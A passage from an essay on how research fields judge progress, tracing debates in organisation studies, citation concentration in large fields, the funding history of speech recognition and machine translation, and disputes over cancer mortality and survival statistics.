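He also argued that theories about organisations help create the organisations they describe, so theorising was too important to leave to a few self-appointed experts. This is a serious problem for using agreement as a sign of progress. If managers run their companies according to a theory because the experts agree on it, the theory may come to look true even though no one has discovered anything.

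Pfeffer (1995), in *Mortality, Reproducibility, and the Persistence of Styles of Theory*, answered that Van Maanen was relying on rhetoric. He said Van Maanen had contrasted an admirable Weick with a Pfeffer suffering from "physics envy", and had promoted a caricature of normal science, Kuhn's name for research within a paradigm. Pfeffer compared the article to that season's vicious election campaigns. Van Maanen replied again in the same issue with *Fear and Loathing in Organization Studies*.

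Pfeffer wanted researchers to use accumulated evidence to weed out theories, while Van Maanen wanted to stop taking "progress" for granted as a standard. Evidence could hardly have settled their dispute, because they disagreed about how to decide which approach is better, the last item on Pfeffer's own list.

The field did not unite afterwards. *Making a life in the field of organization science* (2007) says that "many flowers are still blooming" more than ten years after the debate, so the hostile takeover Pfeffer warned of had apparently not happened. De Cock and Jeanes thought a mild form of his position was winning in theoretical discussions, but that the wider debate had made little difference to how people did research. They also recount a long-standing complaint that hardly anyone in business or government reads the field's journals. Barley's *60th Anniversary Essay* (2016) largely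 shared a colleague's concerns about the state of organisational research. Pfeffer would have expected these complaints, but scholars in unified fields complain too, and nobody knows how management studies would have fared with more agreement.

### Large fields and their most-cited papers

Researchers in a field may also show a kind of agreement by citing the same works year after year. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that in large fields this is a sign of stagnation. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, across 241 Web of Science subjects, and compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

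They used a measure of disruption that depends on how later authors cite a paper. If those authors tend to cite it without also citing the works it drew on, it counts as disruptive. If they cite both, it counts as developing existing ideas. The estimates differ widely with the size of the field:

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
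| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1 percent | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers with disruption scores in the top 5 percent | 8.8% | 0.6% |

Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1 percent of papers rose from 8.6 to 16.7 percent. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent.

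Chu and Evans propose two reasons. Readers and reviewers with too much to read understand new papers by relating them to famous ones, so authors present their work that way and avoid ideas that don't fit. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention before any of them can gather a following. *Too many papers?* (Chu, 2022) contrasts this with the hope, which Chu associates with Pfeffer, that a "thousand flowers" blooming will eventually lead to a breakthrough. Chu concludes that changing a large field from inside is very hard.

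If Chu and Evans are right, a field can have stable reference points and still get stuck, and rewarding people for the number of papers they publish makes this worse. That fits the argument about proxy outputs better than Pfeffer's findings on pay do. But researchers who cite the same famous paper may be doing so to show where their work belongs, and may not agree on much else.

Age could explain some of the pattern, because fields tend to grow as they get older and may also settle on a fruitful set of ideas. Chu and Evans cannot rule this out directly in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. When they controlled for the calendar year and fixed differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would therefore add about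 0.18, a little over a third of the difference in the table. Size still seems to matter, even for experienced researchers. In electrical engineering, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a top paper when the field was ten times larger.

It is also unclear how well citations measure discovery. Chu notes that the same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982. It describes a quick way to measure protein, and biologists can cite a good method for decades while learning a great deal with it. An editorial in the magazine Physics Today, *It's all too much*, rejects this objection for physics because the most-cited papers in the journal Applied Physics Letters are not about methods. One of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a share of a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. Chu and Evans also concede that progress may now happen in specialities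 too small for their categories to identify.

*Below the Surface* (2026) treats their result as one of several signs of decline, along with an estimate that US research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. But it acknowledges that some fields may be mature, with only more precise measurements left to make, and it lists recent fundamental advances in biology, astronomy, quantum computing, mathematics and artificial intelligence. A general decline would show whether agreement helps only if fields with more agreement declined at a different rate.

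### Which experiments biomedical researchers choose

Harty and Shove describe a distinction between "urban" fields, where many researchers compete over a few recognised problems, and "rural" ones, where they spread out over many. Researchers in urban fields agree more about what matters, but they could easily waste effort if they all crowd around the same problems.

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues analysed millions of biomedical articles spanning 30 years. They modelled knowledge as a network that experiments gradually uncover, and compared scientists' actual choices with strategies that would uncover it faster. Scientists mostly explored the neighbourhood of central, important molecules. This probably helped their careers, but it slowed discovery, especially in mature fields, where taking more risks and repeating less would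 have sped it up. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), co-author Evans suggested rewarding whole groups, or funding scientists independently of their projects so that they could balance safe and risky work themselves.

The study comes closer than Pfeffer's evidence to measuring discovery, and it suggests that researchers who agree on what is important can still choose their experiments badly. But it measures success by how quickly scientists map the network. Some connections matter far more to patients than others, and many researchers may study the same molecule because it is important in a common disease. A strategy that maps the network fastest could therefore be slow to find treatments. To know whether it is, someone would have to say which discoveries the end state requires.

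A later analysis, *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research*, also points to path dependence. It examines known relations between compounds, genes and diseases, which scientists can combine to make new discoveries. Scientists had published only a small percentage of the possible combinations, and discoveries accumulated faster when the original facts were close together in the citation network. Scientists may have had good reasons to skip many combinations, since some would have produced nothing useful and others would have been too expensive to test. The percentage also changed little over time, so if old citation links are leading scientists away from useful discoveries, the problem does not seem to be getting much worse.

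## How did speech recognition and machine translation lose their funding and regain direction?

Researchers in machine translation and speech recognition had to change their idea of success. Their history shows the effects of such a change within a field, which comparisons between fields cannot do. In the 1960s critics asked what the US government had got for its money, and both fields later lost their funding. Funding returned in the 1980s, when researchers accepted regular tests on shared data.

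### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating simple Russian sentences into English. Over roughly the next decade, US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. In 1964 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for an outside review by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. John Pierce, an engineer and senior manager at Bell Labs, chaired the committee.

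In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC accepted two reasons for a government to fund such research. The work could be an intellectual challenge with some broad relevance to an agency's mission, or it could clearly promise to save money, improve performance or meet an operational need. The committee decided that the agencies mostly had practical benefits in mind, so it judged the field by whether the government needed machine translation and whether machines could do it.

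The committee found no need for machine translation. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The US Employment Service listed about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, and the committee was puzzled that anyone would pay so much to mechanise a small, depressed industry.

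The machines did not work well either. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output, but people had to correct it, and the whole process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. ALPAC printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology, one of which turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets". The 1954 translations had been more readable, but only because the original text was so simple.

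ALPAC, the National Academies committee, also cited a test in which people given uncorrected machine translations of physics texts read 21 percent more slowly than people given human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Even when editors had corrected the machine's output, comprehension was 13 percent lower. In an appendix on the Air Force's translation facility, the committee counted 43 staff producing 100,000 words of "poor translation" a day, and said that human contractors could do the same work faster for less than half the price.

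ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It also found that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of human or machine translation. The agencies had thus spent ten years pursuing a practical goal without a good test of their progress. ALPAC recommended developing such tests.

Judged by its contribution to linguistics, the field had done rather well. Linguists used to believe that most ordinary sentences were grammatically unambiguous, until computers applied their grammars and produced many possible readings of such sentences. ALPAC thought machine translation had helped start a revolution in linguistics, and wanted agencies to support linguistics as a science, whether or not it helped translators. Some of the Academy's own advisers feared that agencies would read the report and cut linguistics research too, so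 Pierce added a statement suggesting $2.5 million to $3 million a year for it.

Readers of the ALPAC report mostly noticed its criticism. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. The public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless, though the committee had not gone that far, and for years researchers kept quiet about their interest in it.

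### Pierce's letter and McCarthy's reply

In 1969 Pierce made similar criticisms of speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. This time he wrote alone and was much ruder. He said the field attracted money through glamour and deceit, like schemes for turning water into gasoline. He thought most of its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He said a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons. To him, the work had been "an experience, not an experiment", and nobody gained any simple, certain knowledge from it.

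This complaint is more specific than lack of progress. A good experiment is informative even when the result is disappointing. If someone builds a system from a dozen untested parts and it fails, they may not know which part caused the failure, and the next person to build one will be no better off. A field could go on producing new systems this way for years.

Pierce also argued on scientific grounds that people hear surprisingly little of what others say and guess the rest from what they know. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese article named after Pierce's letter, recounts his example of a conversation on a noisy train, which native English speakers can follow but fluent foreigners cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine could not type out general speech unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. According to Furui, this judgement stopped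 speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

John McCarthy, an AI researcher at Stanford, drafted a reply to Pierce's letter in November 1969. He wrote that he was answering mainly because Pierce influenced research funding, and that the letter seemed aimed more at funders than at the researchers it addressed. He also called the ALPAC review a "hatchet job".

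McCarthy agreed with Pierce about the science more than his tone suggested. He accepted that speakers leave out sounds and that typing speech accurately often requires understanding it. But nobody yet knew how far a program could get with sounds and grammar alone, and a computer taking spoken commands might have enough information about the situation to rule out most wrong guesses. He also admitted that results were often obscure and that experimenters were often to blame, but pointed out that computer science was new and its researchers had not yet settled what a good experiment was.

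McCarthy said existing programs could recognise 100 words in real time with 95 percent accuracy, which wasn't good enough to be useful. He hoped that computers ten times as powerful and a few more years of work would change this. In his reply, he didn't propose a way to compare one group's system with another's.

### A programme that met its targets

Despite Pierce's letter, the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), began the five-year Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He committed $3 million a year and hoped to continue the programme for another five years.

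Roberts originally wanted far more than he got. Science Applications Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) records the negotiations as remembered by Bill Woods, who worked for one of the contractors. ARPA asked a group of experts whether, within three years, they could build a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that would understand any number of speakers in real time and with background noise. After a couple of days, the experts said no and listed what they thought they had a good chance of achieving within five years.

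Early experiments supported Pierce's view that people understand speech by using their knowledge of the language as well as the sound. Woods described a test in which people tried to identify sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. They got about 25 percent wrong, even when they could name several possibilities for each sound. When they could also look up words that fitted their partial descriptions and consider what the sentence might mean, they identified 96 percent of the words.

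Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system only had to find the best match among sentences that an artificial grammar allowed, so it could work without understanding English in general. Reddy explains in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that his team combined the permitted sentences and their pronunciations into one large network. As Harpy processed a recording, it followed the best-matching paths and a few close alternatives, and dropped the rest.

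| | ARPA's original request | Target for 1976 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences with the wrong meaning | | Under 10% | 5% |
| Speed | Real time | 300 million computer instructions per second of speech | About ten times faster than the target |

Reddy called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. He gave much of the credit to his team's habit of building experimental systems and throwing them away. An early one, Hearsay-I, got 45 percent of words wrong on average across its tasks. Dragon, its successor, was more accurate but slower. The team then worked out which design choices had helped each system and combined them in Harpy. This was fairly close to the kind of experiment Pierce had said was missing.

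DARPA did not fund the second five years of speech understanding research. In its 1978 budget statement to Congress, it listed speech understanding under "Programs Terminated". It reported that the best system had passed 90 percent accuracy on 1,000 words, and treated the research as complete. The system took about twenty seconds to process each second of speech, but the target had assumed a much faster computer. DARPA left industry and the armed services to build cheap real-time equipment for particular uses.

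The National Research Council gives a less favourable account. Nobody had settled the details of the final tests when the programme began, and people in the field then argued over how the testers had run them. Some researchers and DARPA managers believed the programme had failed.

The test result may not have mattered much. At the workshop in November 1975, ten months before Harpy was first demonstrated, ARPA's programme manager expected the programme to end within a year and worried about who would pay for the work afterwards. In April of that year, J.C.R. Licklider, then head of ARPA's computing office, had warned researchers that the agency's new director, George Heilmeier, wanted a military customer for everything it funded. Heilmeier criticised the speech programme because none of the armed services had arranged to take over its results. He soon became more interested, but only on the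 condition that the military had a clear use for the results.

A victory condition can be precise, difficult and fully met without bringing about the end state the sponsor wanted. The experts had chosen the target because it seemed feasible, but meeting it did not produce anything a military user wanted to buy. In a separate test on spoken digits, Harpy got 2 percent wrong with settings for each speaker, 7 percent with the same settings for everyone, and up to 11 percent over the telephone. Someone who needed to understand strangers on a bad line would have cared more about those error rates than about the 1,011-word vocabulary.

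Woods had presented the target as a reasonable first step, and the field did learn a good deal from it. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) says that Harpy's search method remained the most widely used for decades. Baker, who had built Dragon, went on to co-found a company that sold dictation software based on similar ideas. But ARPA and the researchers had not agreed on a second step, and the people who would have had to fund it had no say in choosing the target.

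### How the common task method worked

The best-known account of what happened next comes from Mark Liberman, a linguist who founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes shared collections of speech and text. According to Liberman, whose account the computational linguist Kenneth Church has retold, Pierce's criticism led to a "funding winter" from 1975 to 1986, when the US government paid for no research on speech recognition or machine translation. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, then persuaded the government to resume funding by promising objective tests.

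Wayne's approach was the common task method. Organisers record and transcribe a large collection of speech. Every group develops its system on the same material, then runs it on unseen recordings. A neutral body scores all the results in the same way. For speech this was the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988.

The main score was the word error rate:

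word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "send the ship to port" and the system types "send a ship port", it has gotten one of the five words wrong and left out another, so its error rate is 40 percent. Researchers can agree on this number even if they disagree about how speech works.

Liberman and Church give several reasons why the method succeeded. It protected funders from glamour and deceit, because a group with an impressive demonstration still had to take the test. Funders could also see whether the error rate was falling, so programme managers had evidence of progress when they asked for more money. Researchers who had resented taking a test twice a year began running it on their own systems every hour, making small changes and keeping whatever lowered the error rate. People also learned so much from taking part that groups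 joined without funding.

The National Research Council's history supports some of this. Participants in the annual evaluations included AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. Everyone quickly adopted the techniques that did best, and these soon appeared in products.

The tests also got harder. Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development* describes how DARPA replaced its first shared collection after five years with one meant for unlimited vocabularies, natural grammar and spontaneous speech. Huang and colleagues chart the word error rate from 1988 onward as researchers moved from people reading aloud, with vocabularies of 1,000, then 5,000, then 20,000 words, to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. The rate fell on one task, then jumped when researchers took up a harder one. Harpy's word error rate on its 1,011-word task had been only 3 percent, but a system with several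 times that rate on a telephone conversation could do far more.

The organisers replaced each task once systems could do it well, which ARPA had failed to do after Harpy. Smallpox eradicators had similarly tightened their targets while keeping the same goal.

### How much of this did the method cause?

Much of this story comes from participants' memories, and most of them had reason to think well of the method. Liberman's consortium supplied many of the datasets, and Church worked in a field that received nearly continuous funding for three decades as a result. Baker and Reddy were writing about their own work.

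Some of the details also conflict with the historical record. ARPA's speech programme began two years after Pierce's letter and ran until 1976, so the letter cannot have cut off all funding, and the winter cannot have begun in 1975. The National Research Council dates DARPA's return to large-scale speech funding to 1984. In DARPA's record of a March 1987 workshop, the manager of the speech recognition programme is a Commander Sears, not Wayne.

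That record confirms that Sears put performance evaluation and shared data high on the agenda, and Doddington says both were central from the start, so the method is well documented. It is harder to establish how much credit Wayne deserves, or whether Liberman is right that no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time. The National Research Council gives a more ordinary reason for the careful rules, which is that managers and researchers wanted to avoid another argument like the one over Harpy.

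Church thought Wayne had done much more than run competitions. He compared research managers to estate agents, who bring buyers and sellers together but never own the house. Many researchers had work to sell, but few people in government knew they needed it, and Wayne was good at finding arguments to persuade them. The speech programme of the 1970s had lacked such buyers. On Church's account, a falling error rate may have helped the field partly because it was easy to explain to funders.

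Better technology also accounts for much of the progress. Huang and colleagues give most of the credit to statistical models, along with vastly more data and computing power. Their central example is the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a series of unseen states. It learns from recordings how likely each state is to produce a given sound or lead to another state. Linguists knew that language was more complicated than this, and AI researchers doubted that such a simple model could replace knowledge of grammar and meaning.

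By the late 1990s, dictation programs based on such models had vocabularies so large that users rarely noticed a limit, though the programs still lacked the intelligence that Pierce had thought necessary. A common score probably helped the field accept the models sooner, because a sceptic could look at the results without first deciding what language is. Even without Wayne, faster computers would presumably have made the models attractive eventually.

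### What the score cost

At first, some speech scientists complained that the tests were "like being in first grade again", with constant instructions and examinations. Engineers who shared Pierce's views objected that no amount of measurement would turn water into gasoline. They were wrong about speech recognition, but right that a good score cannot make an impossible goal possible.

The National Research Council adds that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches, since everyone copied the approach that had just scored best. Some critics considered this part of a wider retreat from basic research at DARPA. A group with an unusual idea might need years to match a mature system, and would score worse on every test until then. Making small changes and keeping the ones that help is a good way to improve an existing approach, but it doesn't show whether a different approach could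 do better.

Something like this may have happened with how programs represented sound. Huang and colleagues describe how, for about 30 years, researchers modified spectrograms in ways that discarded information but improved the results of the statistical models then in use. Around 2010, deep neural networks began to do better, and researchers went back to simpler representations that kept more of the original sound. Researchers could not have known from the score that the earlier changes would become unnecessary. But they could quickly see from it that the new approach was better, and they could combine that approach with much of what they had already built.

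The word error rate is still a proxy, as exposed to Goodhart's law as any other. It counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the". ARPA's target in the 1970s was based on meaning, which is closer to what most users want, and the two measures can differ widely. Hearsay-II, the other system that Carnegie Mellon finished in 1976, made mistakes in about 42 percent of sentences on its harder task but got the meaning wrong in only 26 percent. Speech engineers also learned to expect two to four times as many errors in everyday use as in an official test.

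Dragon Systems, the company Baker founded with his wife Janet in 1982, chose its work differently. Its long-term goal was a program that could take dictation of natural, continuous speech in real time. At each step, its staff aimed for the best recognition that the desktop computers of the day could run in real time. Huang and colleagues say that it differed from other developers mainly in using simpler methods that were more efficient, though their error rate was no lower. The company took 15 years to release the program. It also competed in the official evaluations and took DARPA contracts, so it benefited from the common score while keeping its own definition of success.

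Machine translation raises the same question of whom the work is for. By 1991, DARPA was again funding work on machine-assisted translation, and much of the field went on to concentrate on translating into English. When someone at a conference asked one of Church's colleagues at Microsoft why he was working on translation out of English instead, he suggested that Microsoft wanted to sell things to the rest of the world, while the US government wanted to listen to what other countries were saying.

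## What happened when cancer researchers disagreed about how to measure winning?

Speech researchers won back their funding by agreeing on how to score progress. Cancer researchers had money and a goal anyone could understand, but they argued for years over whether they were getting closer to it.

In December 1971 President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which began what people came to call the War on Cancer. According to *Cancer Patient Survival* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), the law authorised $1.59 billion over three years, gave the director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) more power, and provided for 15 new cancer centres. Nixon said he did not want to raise false hopes, and he promised no particular result, but he assured patients that "everything that can be done by government" would now be done.

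By the mid-1980s NCI aimed to halve the age-adjusted death rate from cancer by 2000 and, before then, to reach a five-year survival rate of 50 percent. As Bailar and Smith pointed out in *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), the institute used death rates to set its future target but survival rates to describe its past progress. NCI's director also cited survival rates as evidence of progress when he asked Congress for the 1985 budget.

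### Incidence, mortality and survival

Incidence is the number of new diagnoses per 100,000 people per year, and mortality is the number of deaths per 100,000 people per year. A survival rate is the percentage of patients who are alive a fixed time after their diagnosis, usually five years.

Cancer is mostly a disease of older people, so an ageing country will have more of it even if medicine stays the same. Suppose that cancer kills 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 each year and 1,000 of every 100,000 people who are older. If a tenth of the population is in the older group, the overall death rate is

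0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145 per 100,000

If the older group grows to 15 percent of the population, the rate rises by a third, to 192.5, though nobody's risk at any given age has changed. To adjust for age, statisticians use the death rates in each age group to calculate the overall rate in one fixed population. In this example, using the original population gives 145 for both years.

The result depends on which fixed population they choose. The US cancer death rate for 1991 is 203.0 per 100,000 using the 1990 population and 215.4 using the 2000 population, so rates from different reports often can't be compared.

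Survival rates need a different correction, because some patients die of other causes. NCI therefore reports relative survival, which is the patients' survival rate divided by the rate for similar people in the general population. If 45 percent of patients and 90 percent of similar people are alive after five years, relative survival is 50 percent.

### How survival can rise while the same people die

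GAO's auditors described an imaginary cancer that kills people ten years after it begins. If 100 people develop it and aren't screened, doctors diagnose it in the sixth year, when symptoms appear. The patients die about four years later, so none survive for five years after diagnosis.

Now suppose a screening programme finds half of these tumours two years earlier, but the treatment is useless. Those 50 patients live for six years after diagnosis, so they count as five-year survivors, but they die on the same dates as before. This is called lead-time bias. If the programme also finds 100 tumours that would never have harmed anyone, survival rises again:

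| | People diagnosed | Alive after five years | Five-year survival | Deaths from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Half of the tumours found two years earlier | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 harmless tumours found as well | 200 | 150 | 75% | 100 |

A treatment that saved 75 of the original 100 people would also produce a 75 percent survival rate. Someone would have to count the deaths to tell the two situations apart.

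Bailar and Smith thought this had happened in real trials of lung cancer screening. Doctors found more cancers in the screened group than in the randomised control group, found them earlier, and recorded much better survival, but overall mortality hardly differed. Similarly, breast cancer diagnoses jumped in 1974, when the wives of the US president and vice president disclosed that they had the disease and health officials promoted mammography, but there was no corresponding change in deaths from it.

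Comparing only patients whose cancer is at the same stage doesn't fully solve the problem. Better scans let doctors find more advanced disease in some patients they would have placed in an early stage. These patients would have been the sickest in the early group, but they are healthier than most of the advanced group. Moving them therefore raises survival in both groups, although nobody lives longer.

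### Bailar and Smith's case for counting deaths

John Bailar, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa collected the main US figures and showed how differently they could describe the same years:

| Measure | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 1962–1982 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 | 1962–1982 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
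| Deaths per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1962–1982 | 170.2 | 185.1 | +8.7% |
| Diagnoses per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1973–1981 | 368.2 | 399.4 | +8.5% |
| Relative five-year survival | 1973–1978 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +2.4 points |

The survival and diagnosis figures covered only white patients. Bailar and Smith observed that a person could give any impression, from overwhelming success to disaster, by choosing among such measures.

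They thought the best single measure was the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined. It adjusts for the size and age of the population, and changes in screening affect it less than they affect survival. Combining all cancers also prevents people from reporting only the ones that support their views. Above all, it measures death, the outcome that matters most to people.

By this measure, they wrote, "we are losing the war against cancer". They called some 35 years of work, mainly on treatment, "a qualified failure". They acknowledged that deaths had fallen notably among patients under 30, but this group accounted for only 1 or 2 percent of cancer deaths. They wanted to move research toward prevention, even if that meant cutting some work on treatment. They admitted that nobody could be sure prevention would work better, but pointed out that about 20 years of half-hearted effort had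 reversed the historic rise in smoking.

### The critics' objections

Vincent DeVita, NCI's director, told the institute's advisory board that the article was "irresponsible, purposefully misleading". In one of many letters to the journal, he and David Korn of Stanford University objected that death rates are slow to reflect new treatments. The special funding began in 1972, and many of the people who died of cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed by 1975. A New York oncologist added that doctors had not widely used chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery until the 1980s.

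Bailar and Smith answered that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis. Breast cancer was the main exception, but it caused only 9 percent of cancer deaths. Any major improvement by 1981 should therefore have shown up in the 1983 figures, and they saw none. This was a good answer about treatments already in general use, but it couldn't show what would happen once doctors adopted the newer ones.

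Another objection was that smoking had driven up the total. Without lung cancer, the age-adjusted death rate had fallen by 13 percent since 1950 instead of rising by 8 percent. Bailar and Smith replied that anyone who left out lung cancer should also leave out cancers of the stomach and cervix, which had declined for reasons that had little to do with treatment. The rate for all other cancers was 130.1 in 1950 and 128.9 in 1980. Leaving out all three seems reasonable for judging treatment, but it makes little sense to exclude the cancer that kills the most people if the goal is fewer cancer deaths.

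Lung cancer also complicated the case for prevention. David Mann, a doctor in Massachusetts, wrote that the disease was the best example of prevention failing, since people had known for 22 years how to avoid it. Albert Braverman, an oncologist in Brooklyn, asked how many other cancers anyone knew how to prevent, and thought the money should go to basic research.

The combined rate also hid differences between age groups. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas found that between 1950 and 1980 death rates had fallen in every five-year age group from 30 to 49 and risen in every older one. The rate fell by 31 percent among people aged 30 to 34, from 25.1 to 17.3 per 100,000, and rose by 21 percent among those aged 65 to 69, from 597.6 to 722.7. Bailar and Smith replied that the rise was far more important than the fall because it was about 16 times as large in deaths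 per 100,000.

R.P. Wise of the US Food and Drug Administration suggested counting the years of life lost before age 65. By this measure, the toll of cancer fell 4.1 percent between 1979 and 1984. Bailar and Smith objected that this treated some lives as worth less than others and ignored deaths after 65.

More data could not have settled this exchange, because people who mainly want to prevent early deaths have a somewhat different goal from people who want fewer cancer deaths at any age. "Beating cancer" describes both goals, so the two groups could believe they agreed until they had to choose a statistic.

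### Doll's forecast and GAO's review

The strongest reply came from the British epidemiologist Richard Doll. In *Progress Against Cancer*, Doll (1989) agreed that deaths were the right thing to count but called Bailar and Smith's assessment "profoundly wrong". Cancer in old people can result from smoking or other exposures decades earlier, so part of the rise in the total reflected how people had lived long before the War on Cancer. Recent changes in treatment and behaviour would show up first among the young.

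Doll examined cancer deaths among people aged 20 to 44 in England and Wales, counting each type of cancer separately for men and women. Between the early 1950s and the early 1980s, death rates fell by more than 10 percent in 28 of the 49 categories and rose by more than 10 percent in 13. Among people under 20, cancer death rates fell by 37 to 55 percent in the four countries he compared, and he credited this almost entirely to better treatment.

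Not all of the improvement was due to cancer research. Deaths from stomach cancer had fallen dramatically without any effective new treatment, and Doll suspected this was because refrigerators kept food better preserved and people were eating more fruit and vegetables. But his method implied that total death rates should fall as these younger generations aged, which others could check. He concluded that "we are clearly winning the war".

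GAO's auditors tried to find out how much of the improvement in survival was real. They interviewed experts at leading cancer centres about 12 common cancers and looked at three kinds of evidence: whether bias was likely, whether trends in diagnoses and deaths fitted the survival figures, and whether doctors had changed anything that could plausibly have helped. They counted an improvement as real if at least two of the three supported it. They concluded that patients with 11 of the 12 cancers were living longer than in 1950, though often not by as much as the published rates suggested. The largest gains were in the rarer cancers. Because the method relied heavily on expert opinion, it could not establish the size of the real gains.

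GAO recommended that NCI's annual statistics warn readers about these biases, and the US health department agreed.

### The 1990 committee and the 1997 follow-up

The Senate asked NCI to set up a committee on how to measure progress, which reported in 1990. Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, summarise its recommendations. The committee wanted officials to consider three things:

- direct measures, meaning mortality, incidence and survival, including patients' quality of life
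- signs of future change, such as a fall in smoking
- new knowledge that might help later

It considered the direct measures central. The list gave officials a fuller picture, and counting changes in smoking partly answered the complaint that death rates respond slowly. But the dispute had mainly been about mortality and survival, and listing both did not settle what to conclude when they gave conflicting results.

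Bailar and Heather Gornik, both at the University of Chicago, then extended the earlier analysis to 1994. The age-adjusted death rate was 6 percent higher than in 1970, but it had peaked in 1991 and fallen by 1 percent since then. Since 1970, the rate had fallen by about 25 percent among people under 55 and risen by 15 to 20 percent among older people.

They complained that at a press conference, the government and the American Cancer Society had exaggerated the recent decline by adjusting the rates to the populations of 1940 and 1970. Those populations were younger, so the falling rates among young people counted for more.

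Bailar and Gornik expected the decline to continue, mainly because fewer people were smoking. They also credited better treatment for the much-improved outlook for children, whose cancer death rates had fallen by about half since the 1970s. But children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993, and Bailar and Gornik still thought the effect of new treatments on total deaths had been "largely disappointing".

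NCI missed its target for 2000 by a wide margin. Figures in Bailar's *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* (2003) show that the age-adjusted death rate in 1999 was only about 3 percent lower than in 1984.

### Why deaths have fallen since 1991

The decline in the death rate sped up from an average of 1 percent a year between 1991 and 2001 to 1.5 percent a year between 2001 and 2023, according to *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 the rate was 141.4 per 100,000, 34 percent below the peak. The American Association for Cancer Research's latest report gives the decline as 35 percent, according to The Cancer Letter's *U.S. cancer death rate declined 35% since 1991* (2026).

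The improvement looks larger when measured from the peak than from the start of the War on Cancer. Linking this series to Bailar and Gornik's suggests the death rate is roughly 30 percent lower than in 1970. If it keeps falling by 1.5 percent a year, it will reach half the 1984 rate in about 2043, more than 40 years after NCI's deadline. Meanwhile, the number of deaths has kept rising as the population has grown and aged, reaching 613,352 in 2023.

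Siegel and colleagues estimate that the decline had prevented 4.8 million deaths by 2023. They calculated how many people would have died if the death rates for each age and sex had stayed at their peak, then subtracted the actual deaths. They credit less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but this method can't measure how much each contributed.

The decline in smoking clearly contributed a great deal to the fall in cancer deaths. The share of Americans who smoked fell from 42 percent in 1964 to 11 percent in 2023. Among men, the lung cancer death rate fell 59 percent, from 89.9 per 100,000 in 1991 to an average of 37.2 from 2019 to 2023. *Annual Report to the Nation* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that progress against lung cancer is the biggest reason for the recent decline in overall cancer deaths. The latest lung cancer death rate for both sexes combined is 30.2 per 100,000 for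 2020 to 2024, according to *Statistics at a Glance* from SEER, NCI's cancer registry programme.

But smoking can't account for the whole decline in cancer deaths. Breast, prostate and colorectal cancer aren't strongly associated with smoking, yet Boscoe (2019), writing for North America's association of cancer registries, calculated that their combined death rate had fallen by about 2.2 percent a year since 1991, compared with 1.5 percent for lung cancer.

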